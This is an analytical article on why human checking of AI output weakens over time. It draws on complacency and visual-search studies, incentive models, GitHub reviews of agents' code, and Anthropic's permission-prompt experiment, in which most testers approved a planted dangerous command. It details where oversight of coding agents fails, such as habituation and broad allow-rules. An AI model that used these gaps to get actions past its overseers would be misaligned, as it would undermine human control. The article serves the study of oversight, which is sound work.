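| Where people can step in | Before using a suggestion | At each checkpoint | At the gates, and when the system reports an exception |

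The AI-led workflow saves the most labor, but how easily people can catch its errors depends a lot on where the gates are. If the model leaves out one shop's sales at the start, every later figure will be consistent with the mistake, and a manager who sees only the finished report will have little reason to suspect it. The exceptions don't help much here, because the system can report only the problems it detects. A gate directly after data collection would make this error much easier to find.

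Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the arrangement that organizations consider workable for it, and argue that this link explains why uniform oversight fails. Their argument seems plausible even without the details of their framework. If a firm requires the same sign-off for meeting notes as for loan refusals, its staff will either waste time on the notes or get used to signing quickly.

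A formal arrangement still leaves a lot to the individual, because an organization chart doesn't show how the human in the loop works with the AI. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* that people do this in three radically different ways. "Cyborgs" go back and forth with the AI throughout a task, "centaurs" divide the task and keep part of it for themselves, and "self-automators" hand over nearly all of it.

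One company in the *Working with AI* interviews had introduced an AI tool for approving documents. According to Huxiu, some of the company's reviewers finished a case within two minutes, while others needed more than ten. Management wanted to double the reviewers' output and was considering gift cards as an incentive. Without knowing what share of errors the fast and slow reviewers each caught, the company could reward people who had stopped reading the documents.

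When nobody has assigned the checking, it usually falls to whoever receives the output. The same interviews describe "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-generated instructions that a heavy user sends to the IT team. The sender may spend a few seconds on a message that takes the recipient more than ten minutes to understand. One employee said in a group chat that they would not read colleagues' AI emails. Recipients are also poorly placed to check these messages because they usually haven't seen the request or the data behind them. A law firm in the study instead assigned junior and senior lawyers to review and revise the model's first drafts together.

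Some employees have to answer for decisions they can't change. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, including a study of a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. The bank used an AI system to decide on loan applications. Loan officers could not override it, but they had to explain its decisions to customers. The system gave a few bullet points to explain each rejection, and the officers often found them baffling. It might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

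The officers worried that admitting their confusion would damage their standing as experts. So they hid the system's role and gave familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income requirements because of inflation, even when these played no part in the decision. Customers noticed that the explanations didn't fit their circumstances, and some moved to another bank.

Across all three industries, employees rarely passed on AI output unchanged, but changing an output isn't the same as reviewing it. The loan officers rewrote the explanation and left the decision as it was, so they caught no wrongful rejections at this step. Their explanations probably also made errors harder to correct later, because a customer told that the problem is their credit history will dispute that history and not the rule that the system applied.

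By contrast, recruiters at a global consumer goods company, which the researchers studied from 2018 to 2022, enthusiastically adopted a tool that used data on past employees to predict how suitable candidates were. Harvard Business Review attributes such differences mainly to who employees answer to and who they have to convince. Both the bank's and the recruiters' systems made predictions rather than drafting text. A language model would give loan officers more fluent explanations, which might reduce their embarrassment but would not give them any power over the decision.

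### What predicts close checking

When people have a choice, they check some AI output more closely than the rest. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked twelve regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. How closely the interviewees checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Eight of the twelve were students, so the interviews are better evidence about personal habits than about offices with formal review.

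Checking more when more is at stake makes sense if people judge the stakes correctly. An analyst may regard a growth figure as routine while the client is using it to decide whether to close a shop. Lack of time is more dangerous, because people may not notice its effect. One interviewee admitted to deliberately lowering their standards when rushed, but another thought they might do so without realizing it.

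Anthropic's engineers also considered how much work verifying something takes compared with producing it. Suppose an analyst needs three hours to write a report that a model can draft in a few minutes. If checking the draft takes an hour and correcting it takes half an hour, the model saves about an hour and a half. But if the report is mostly about the client's market and confirming every statement takes three hours, the model saves nothing unless the analyst skips some of the checking. People therefore have the strongest incentive to skip checks when checking takes a long time.

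Skilled people can sometimes do a task faster themselves than they can review and correct an AI's version. Kristen Swanson, who leads research on AI fluency at Anthropic, calls the time spent on review and correction the "discernment tax" (The News International, *Anthropic's AI expert spends half her time saying no*, 2026). Review time also depends on how much the AI produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that reading everything their Claude agents produce would take even the company's non-technical employees half their working week.

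The *Looks Fine to Me* interviews suggest that people check more carefully when a task interests them. Engineers in Anthropic's 2025 survey said that 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves, so a good deal of that work may be checked less carefully.

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment to see how well people check when nothing visibly goes wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automated tests fail, and in the last two it had a defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

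Participants found and fixed the undetected defects in 28 of 71 cases, a catch rate of 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Catch rates rose with Python skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Catch rates also varied widely with the defect, from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another.

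A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came directly after one with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the exact rate is unreliable.

Neither the interviews nor the experiment found a single behavior that managers could rely on to recognize careful checking. A short prompt can come from somebody who isn't paying attention or from somebody who knows exactly what they want. A long exchange with an agent may consist only of complaints that the code still doesn't work. In the experiment, typing speed, cursor movements, eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the defects people caught from the ones they missed.

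Time was a better sign of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they caught it (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), possibly because they were reading or thinking. A manager who measured review by counting comments or clicks would miss this time.

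Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated themselves higher didn't check more than people who rated themselves lower. But the sixteen participants who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they had caught it. If a reviewer who normally reports a 4 reports a 3, it is probably worth having someone else look at that work.

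## Why checking weakens when most output is good

Over months of mostly good output, checking can weaken for any of three reasons, without anyone deciding that it should. A reviewer who has read forty good reports in a row expects the next one to be good too. Careful reading also turns up errors less often when most reports are good, and a firm that has had no recent complaints has little reason to insist on it.

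### Watching a machine that is usually right

The classic experiment on complacency comes from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for faults. The routine missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves.

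*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in more detail for a group of 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from the middle of its scale. Usually the automation detected and corrected this. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. For some participants, the automation corrected a constant share of these faults, either 87.5 or 56.25 percent. For the others, the share switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

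All the participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. Those whose automation switched in reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose automation was constantly reliable caught far fewer. In the 1993 paper, the gap opened after about 20 minutes. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who see a machine behave the same way each time form an early opinion of it and stop revising that opinion.

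People became complacent only when they had other things to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. A reviewer who reads reports between phone calls is more like the participants who also had to steer. The level of reliability made no significant difference in the 1992 report, where people with seven missed faults to catch every ten minutes did no better than people with two. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

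### Rare errors are easier to miss

Research on visual search finds that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. They missed 16 percent when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

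It also affects professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and calls it stubborn. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, mammogram readers missed 30 percent of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12 percent of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The images were equally hard in both settings, so difficulty can't explain the gap.

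The prevalence effect seems to apply separately to each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who regularly finds wrong dates in a model's reports may still miss the one report that names the wrong client.

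Checking weakens partly because attention wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time, and concluded that people missed the rare targets mainly because their minds wandered (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Some misses in laboratory studies are also hasty answers that people correct if they get the chance. Telling reviewers which errors matter most helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

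Reading a report differs from searching an image, though scanning a page of figures for a wrong one is similar. People miss many errors in AI output even when errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. About a quarter of the ratings they saw contained planted errors, and the experts caught 44 percent of these. They caught 55 percent of the ratings that were off by four points, but 29 percent of those off by two.

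### Does variation between runs keep reviewers alert?

A language model's variation from run to run probably won't keep office reviewers alert the way varying reliability did in the simulator. For the participants who stayed alert, the automation's average reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. A model that gets 5 percent of reports wrong, month after month, has constant reliability, even though nobody can predict which reports will be wrong. The participants who became complacent had similar automation, which missed faults at unpredictable moments but at a steady overall rate.

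A vendor's update does change the average, and so does moving the model to a harder kind of work. But reviewers respond to variation only if they notice it. In the simulator, every missed fault was visible as a pointer off center, and when a participant pressed the right key, the pointer returned to the middle, confirming the catch. But a bad report is written in the same confident prose as a good one. The reviewer can see that two drafts use different words, but these differences are mostly harmless and don't show whether the sales total is right. People might even learn from them to ignore differences between runs.

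Variation between runs might keep reviewers attentive when failures are obvious, for instance when an agent's code crashes. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants seemed more careful right after a task with failing tests, though perhaps not for long. For variation to have the same effect with client reports, reviewers would need to learn soon after checking which drafts had been wrong, and most offices don't collect that information.

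### When a check stops paying

Even a reviewer whose attention never slipped might have good reason to check less. A check is worth its cost only if

error rate × catch rate × loss from an escaped error > cost of the check

Suppose a quick check of a client report costs $5 of the reviewer's time and catches 80 percent of errors, and an error that gets through costs the firm $1,000. If 5 percent of reports contain an error, each check prevents an average loss of $40 (0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000). If only 0.1 percent do, each check prevents an average loss of 80 cents. A check costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 0.625 percent ($5 ÷ (0.8 × $1,000)).

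The reviewer's calculation differs from the firm's because the reviewer bears the effort of checking but not the $1,000 loss. The firm might therefore offer a bonus for each error caught. The bonus has to be at least $5 divided by the chance that a check finds an error for checking to be worthwhile to the reviewer.

| Error rate | Average loss prevented by one check | Smallest bonus per caught error that covers the check |
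|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $125 |
| 1% | $8 | $625 |
| 0.625% | $5 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $0.80 | $6,250 |

Below the break-even rate, the bonus is larger than the loss it prevents, and it also becomes very rare. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, someone who checked all of the firm's 300 reports a year would earn the $6,250 bonus about once every four years, which gives them little reason to read any one report carefully.

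The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but people can read for two minutes or for twenty. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long they should read, assuming that an undetected error is equally likely to turn up in each further minute. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes lost later if it escapes. Checking saves time overall only if the model's error rate q is above q† = κ/(c − R), and the best reading time is then κ × ln(q/q†). Lijo's example sets κ at 5, R at 10 and c at 600, which gives a threshold of about 0.85 percent.

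Under these assumptions, a reviewer who knows the model's error rate lets errors through in the same share of reports however good the model is, until it becomes good enough not to check at all. In Lijo's example, a reviewer facing an error rate of 10 percent should read for about 12 minutes and will catch about 92 percent of the errors. If the model's error rate falls to 2 percent, the reviewer should read for about 4 minutes and will catch about 58 percent. Errors escape in 0.85 percent of reports both times. The catch rate has dropped by more than a third, which counts as oversight erosion, yet the reviewer was right to read for less time, and the firm has saved eight minutes per report. The escape rate stays exactly constant only under Lijo's assumption about how people find errors, and changes under others.

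Problems arise when reviewers misjudge how often the model is wrong. Suppose it gets 10 percent of reports wrong and the reviewer believes the figure is 1 percent. The reviewer will then read for less than a minute and miss errors in about 8.5 percent of reports. In Lijo's example, this tenfold overtrust takes up 33.5 minutes per report, including the time later lost to missed errors, while tenfold distrust takes up only about 7. Trusting a model too little is therefore safer than trusting it too much, at least when missed errors waste this much time.

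Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions put the error rate at a tenth of the true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. It let none through when given the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit costs, so it isn't evidence about people.

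Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a related result with a model of a worker who divides limited time between doing each project well and doing more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI improves the total result. If the worker overrates it, a better AI can make the total worse over some range of AI quality, because the worker reduces effort faster than the AI improves. Underrating the AI only slows the gains. Both models suggest that a firm should tell its reviewers the measured error rate for their own kind of report. Few firms know that rate.

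### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argued in 2025 that better AI makes human oversight more expensive, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) explain the mechanism in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. A firm usually can't observe how hard someone has checked, so it pays for correct results. But a reviewer who checks nothing still hands in correct reports whenever the model is right, which is 95 percent of the time at a 5 percent error rate and 99.9 percent at a 0.1 percent error rate. Checking changes the reviewer's pay only when the model is wrong and the reviewer notices. With the $5 check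 and the 80 percent catch rate, the firm has to pay at least $125 per correct report to make checking worthwhile at the 5 percent error rate, and at least $6,250 at the 0.1 percent rate.

These amounts are the same as the bonuses in the table, but the firm now pays them for almost every report. A bonus per caught error costs the firm an average of only $5 per report at any error rate, because the larger the bonus, the less often the firm pays it. The claim that better AI makes oversight costlier is therefore true when reviewers are paid for accurate results, but not for every kind of pay. With bonuses for caught errors, though, someone has to confirm that each draft really was wrong, and reviewers have a reason to report trivial faults.

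Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate schemes don't solve the problem as long as pay depends only on accuracy and can't be negative. Spot checks on a random sample fail, and so does rewarding reviewers who agree with one another. They propose planting known errors among the drafts and paying reviewers for catching them, so that the reward for attention depends on how often the firm plants errors rather than how often the model makes them.

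These results describe people who care only about money and effort. Most reviewers earn a salary, and many would be ashamed to approve a wrong report. Knowledge at Wharton says that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but it is an assumption in the mathematics rather than a result.

According to the same summary, a rational manager may respond to the paradox by delaying better AI, relying on AI entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In an earlier model from *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an employer who wants effort from people is also more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

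The evidence that people make better decisions with a worse AI tool is weak. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes. Some used an AI tool that was right 85 percent of the time, some used one that was right 75 percent of the time, and others had no AI. Recruiters with the better tool reportedly spent less time on each resume, but their decisions were right 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent with the worse tool and 72.3 percent with none. Collins (2024), who examines the figures in *Human-AI collaboration*, regards these accuracy rates as about the same. A measure that used the recruiters' stated confidence favored the worse tool, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. The tools also came with differently worded descriptions, which may have caused some of the effect.

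The recruiters with the better tool lowered accuracy from 85 to about 74 percent by changing its recommendations, so they would have done best to accept them all. The study is therefore better evidence that people put in less effort with a good tool than that their reduced effort did harm. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

A more practical suggestion in the Wharton summary is to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know which work to check. Average accuracy doesn't show whether a system is predictable in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

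### How shortcuts become the standard

Reviewers also learn how much checking is enough from what their organization has accepted before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and engineers had known of problems with these joints since the late 1970s.

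In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) argues that the Challenger disaster was caused by a mistake that built up over years, not by misconduct. After each flight with damaged seals, engineers investigated, made repairs and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. The repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and damage that would once have caused alarm became normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

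This happened even though people at NASA followed every prescribed procedure, as the magazine Astronomy recounts. Vaughan adds in a later chapter, *System Effects*, that so many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission that seal damage didn't stand out as a sign of danger. The same was true of the foam debris that preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, studied a case in which people did depart from procedure. On April 14, 1994, two American fighter jets over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard, even though a radar plane was controlling the fighters (New World Encyclopedia, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*). In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling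 of practice from written procedure". Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, examine the accident as a loss of control over safety at several levels of the organization, which also makes it hard to blame on one careless pilot.

Both processes could occur at the consulting firm. Suppose its rule requires a second person to look up every claim about a client's market. In a busy month, the second person looks up only the surprising ones, and no client complains. That becomes the standard at the start of the next busy month, and eventually the second person just reads the page to see whether it sounds right. This is practical drift, and an auditor would find it by comparing the work with the written rule. Normalization of deviance is harder to find because the file would be complete. The firm might look up every claim, record that a few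 have no source, and accept a few more unsourced claims each quarter because the last ones did no harm.

Better models make such shortcuts look safer. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error and the firm sends out 25 reports in a month without checking any, it has about a 7 percent chance of sending out no errors. If 2 percent contain an error, the chance is about 60 percent. The client may not notice an error for months, so the firm gets little warning that it is checking too little.

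Vaughan and Snook both started from disasters and worked backwards. Their studies show how harmless shortcuts can add up to a catastrophe, but can't show how often they do. Many organizations must have dropped a pointless check without any harm.

### When less checking still gives better results

Results can improve while checking gets worse. Suppose a model makes errors in 10 percent of reports and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so 2.0 percent of reports reach clients with errors. A better model then makes errors in only 2 percent of reports, but the reviewers, who now rarely find anything, catch just 14 percent of them. The share of reports that reach clients with errors is then 0.02 × 0.86, or 1.7 percent, slightly lower than before. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured declines in code review.

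If the reviewers had kept catching 80 percent of errors, only 0.4 percent of reports would have gone out with one. The check would then prevent an average loss of $16, but at a catch rate of 14 percent it prevents only $2.80. If it still costs $5, it is no longer worth doing. The firm should either repair the check or drop it, but the weak version is easy to keep because nothing seems to be wrong.

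The total number of errors that escape can also fall while the number of serious ones rises. Suppose one report in a thousand contains an error serious enough to lose the client, and the new model makes such errors as often as the old one. When the catch rate falls from 80 to 14 percent, the number of these errors that escape rises from 2 to almost 9 in every 10,000 reports, even though the total falls. Reviewers might catch serious errors more often than minor ones, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with large ones. But serious errors can be hard to notice, and the baggage game suggests that people miss the rarest kinds most.

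Averages are also misleading when errors occur together. An escape rate of 1.7 percent could mean about five wrong reports a year, each with a different mistake, or one month in five years when a change in the data format makes all 25 reports wrong. The firm can apologize for individual wrong reports, but it might not survive the bad month. Before that month, the reviewers would have gone years without seeing an error.

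A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each catch 14 percent of errors independently, together they catch 26 percent. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on people who label data, warns that people who get used to rarely seeing a target tend to miss it together. In the extreme case, the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed.

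The number of escaped errors depends on how many reports go out as well as on the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half. Similarly, if the consulting firm used its better model to send out 900 reports a year instead of 300, the number with an escaped error would rise from 6 to about 15, despite the lower rate.

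Finally, the model may get worse again. If an update or a new kind of client pushes the error rate back up to 10 percent while reviewers still catch only 14 percent of errors, 8.6 percent of reports will go out with errors, more than four times the original rate. Reviewers may not recover quickly. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors when it later went wrong. Reviewers may also have lost some of the skill that checking needs, a danger the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

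In the flight simulator, the researchers shut the automation off completely for the last 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues report that people who had worked with automation of constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than those who had worked with automation of varying reliability. The participants could see the pointers moving off center, whereas a reviewer whose model has become worse may see no such sign if its reports are still well written.

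## Approving each change: code review and permission prompts

The flight simulator experiments lasted about two hours, but some records from software work now cover months of checking agents' code. These records exist because developers' tools log who approved what and when.

Developers check an agent's work at two points. While the agent is working, a permission prompt asks the user to approve a single action. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). When the agent has finished, it can open a pull request, which shows a reviewer the old and new lines of code. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve, and after approval someone merges the change into the project.

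A pull request shows a whole piece of work, and a team can usually reverse a bad one after merging it. A permission prompt may show only a one-line command to delete a folder. The user can't judge whether the folder matters without knowing what the agent is trying to do, and may not be able to recover the folder once it is deleted.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

In the first half of 2025, agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex were already submitting pull requests to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how people's reviews of this code changed with practice in *Habituation at the Gate*. They analysed 11,429 reviews, written over almost seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Half did 17 reviews or fewer, and 52 did at least 50.

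Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1 percent of the earlier reviews and 36.8 percent of the later ones. The gap was wider between the tenth of reviews where the reviewer had the least experience and the tenth where the reviewer had the most.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
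| Request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

About 52 percent of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and 20 percent did not change.

Part of the rise in the approval rate may reflect fewer rounds of comments before the same approval. The rate is the share of reviews that approve, and one pull request can receive several reviews. A reviewer who comments twice on every pull request and then approves it has a rate of 33 percent. If they comment only once before approving, their rate rises to 50 percent, even though they still approve every pull request.

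The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers took more care. Yu and colleagues think the queues got longer and reviewers spent less time reading, though the study had no record of reading time.

### Changed reviewers or better code

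Approvals should rise if agents write better code, and all four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates during 2025. The researchers therefore looked for signs that the change in approvals came from the reviewers.

If updates explained the rise, approval should depend on the date, because an update reaches everyone at about the same time. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each of 343 reviewers to test whether approval rose with experience, measured by the number of reviews the person had done, or with the date. It rose with experience for 65 percent of reviewers and with the date for only 46 percent. This evidence is useful but not strong, because a person's later reviews also have later dates, and with so few reviews per person it is hard to separate the two influences.

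The median number of changed lines per pull request didn't change either, though line count doesn't measure how well the code is written.

Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects, and 728 reviewers appeared in both sets. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7 percent of the time and people's code 37.8 percent of the time. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1 percent and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher. Reviewers had evidently not become lenient about everything, but the mix of work may have changed. If developers gave agents the simple changes and kept the harder ones for themselves, approval of human code would fall without any change in standards.

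Among reviewers who had dealt with more than one agent, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues take this as a hint that the reviewers had changed, since three companies' products would be unlikely to improve by such similar amounts. But the comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and in the full group of reviewers, only Copilot's rise was clearly distinguishable from zero.

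Another explanation fits most of these results. The person reviewing an agent's pull request may also have given the agent the task, and people who have done this thirty times probably write clearer instructions and choose more suitable tasks. The code they receive would then improve with their experience, whichever agent they used, and human contributors would see no benefit.

Yu and colleagues discuss three interpretations. Reviewers may have calibrated their trust, approving more because the agents had proved reliable. They may have been overloaded, so that pull requests waited longer and eventually got through. Or approving may have become a habit, so that they stopped inspecting closely. Yu and colleagues favor habit combined with a growing workload, because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed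 left about as many as before. They argue that reviewers who had merely gained trust would approve more but keep inspecting as deeply.

A drop in comments doesn't establish that reviewers became less careful. Reviewers mostly comment when they find a problem, so if the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less. Lighter inspection can also be justified when reviewers' trust matches the agent's reliability. Separating these explanations would require an independent measure of the code's quality, such as the number of bugs later found in approved changes. Yu and colleagues had no such measure and call its absence crucial. They have good evidence that people treated agents' code differently after a few months, but their data can't show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the problems.

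Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million events, such as code changes, task updates and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes in firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period in firms that had not yet. After adoption, reviews took longer, more code updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Review became a bottleneck that kept some of the extra code from becoming finished software.

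Both findings could be right. Chen and Stratton measured how reviews change when a firm adopts agents, while Yu and colleagues measured how one person's reviewing changes as they see more of the agents' work. Reviewers might comment heavily when agents first arrive and then slowly relax. Companies also have to run the code they approve, which may keep their reviewers stricter than open-source volunteers. Still, longer reviews and more revisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers in general approve agents' code with little scrutiny.

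### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users approve permission prompts far more readily than pull requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for prompts at 97 percent in August 2026. The company had reported 93 percent in March, but the difference may not mean much because users had meanwhile been changing which commands trigger a prompt.

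As with the client reports, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since nearly all of the commands may be harmless. Anthropic contrasts the figure with the response to Claude's plans for a task, which users reject 39 percent of the time. This shows that people using the same product often refuse when they have something to disagree about. But a plan contains more to dispute than a command that lists the files in a folder, and users who reject a plan may just be asking for a different approach.

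Reading every prompt properly would also take a lot of time. Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts. A developer who gets 200 prompts a day and needs 20 seconds to understand each one would spend more than an hour a day on them, nearly all of it on commands that were fine.

Many users respond by switching prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5 percent of these rules as allowing any command and another 43 percent as allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts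 turned off completely.

These settings are better evidence of a change over months than the approval rate is. They can also change while the official procedure stays the same. If the consulting firm required an analyst to approve every command that an agent runs, that rule would still be in the manual after the analyst exempted all Python programs. A manager would have to open the analyst's settings to discover the exemption.

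### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To see whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The displayed command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

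Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a separate automated check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers or only auto mode stopped, and the other counts can be calculated from those figures.

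| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers would have added very little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. That is about 5 percent, well below their overall refusal rate, which suggests that the commands the software missed were also hard for people to catch.

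Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check worked equally well throughout the session. Claude Code's users refuse 3 percent of prompts, and someone who refused that share at random would stop 3 percent of the dangerous commands, only slightly fewer than the testers stopped after 50 prompts.

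This measures the catch rate directly, which the pull request study does not. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. A decline over one session also doesn't show that the catch rate declines over months, because people may start the next day refreshed. And habituation during the session explains only part of the problem, since testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on.

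Real users might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own work is at risk has more reason to read the prompts. But real mistakes are probably less obvious than a planted command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Anthropic also published these results to justify making auto mode the default in a product it sells. Its figures for the experiment leave out how many harmless commands the automated check blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

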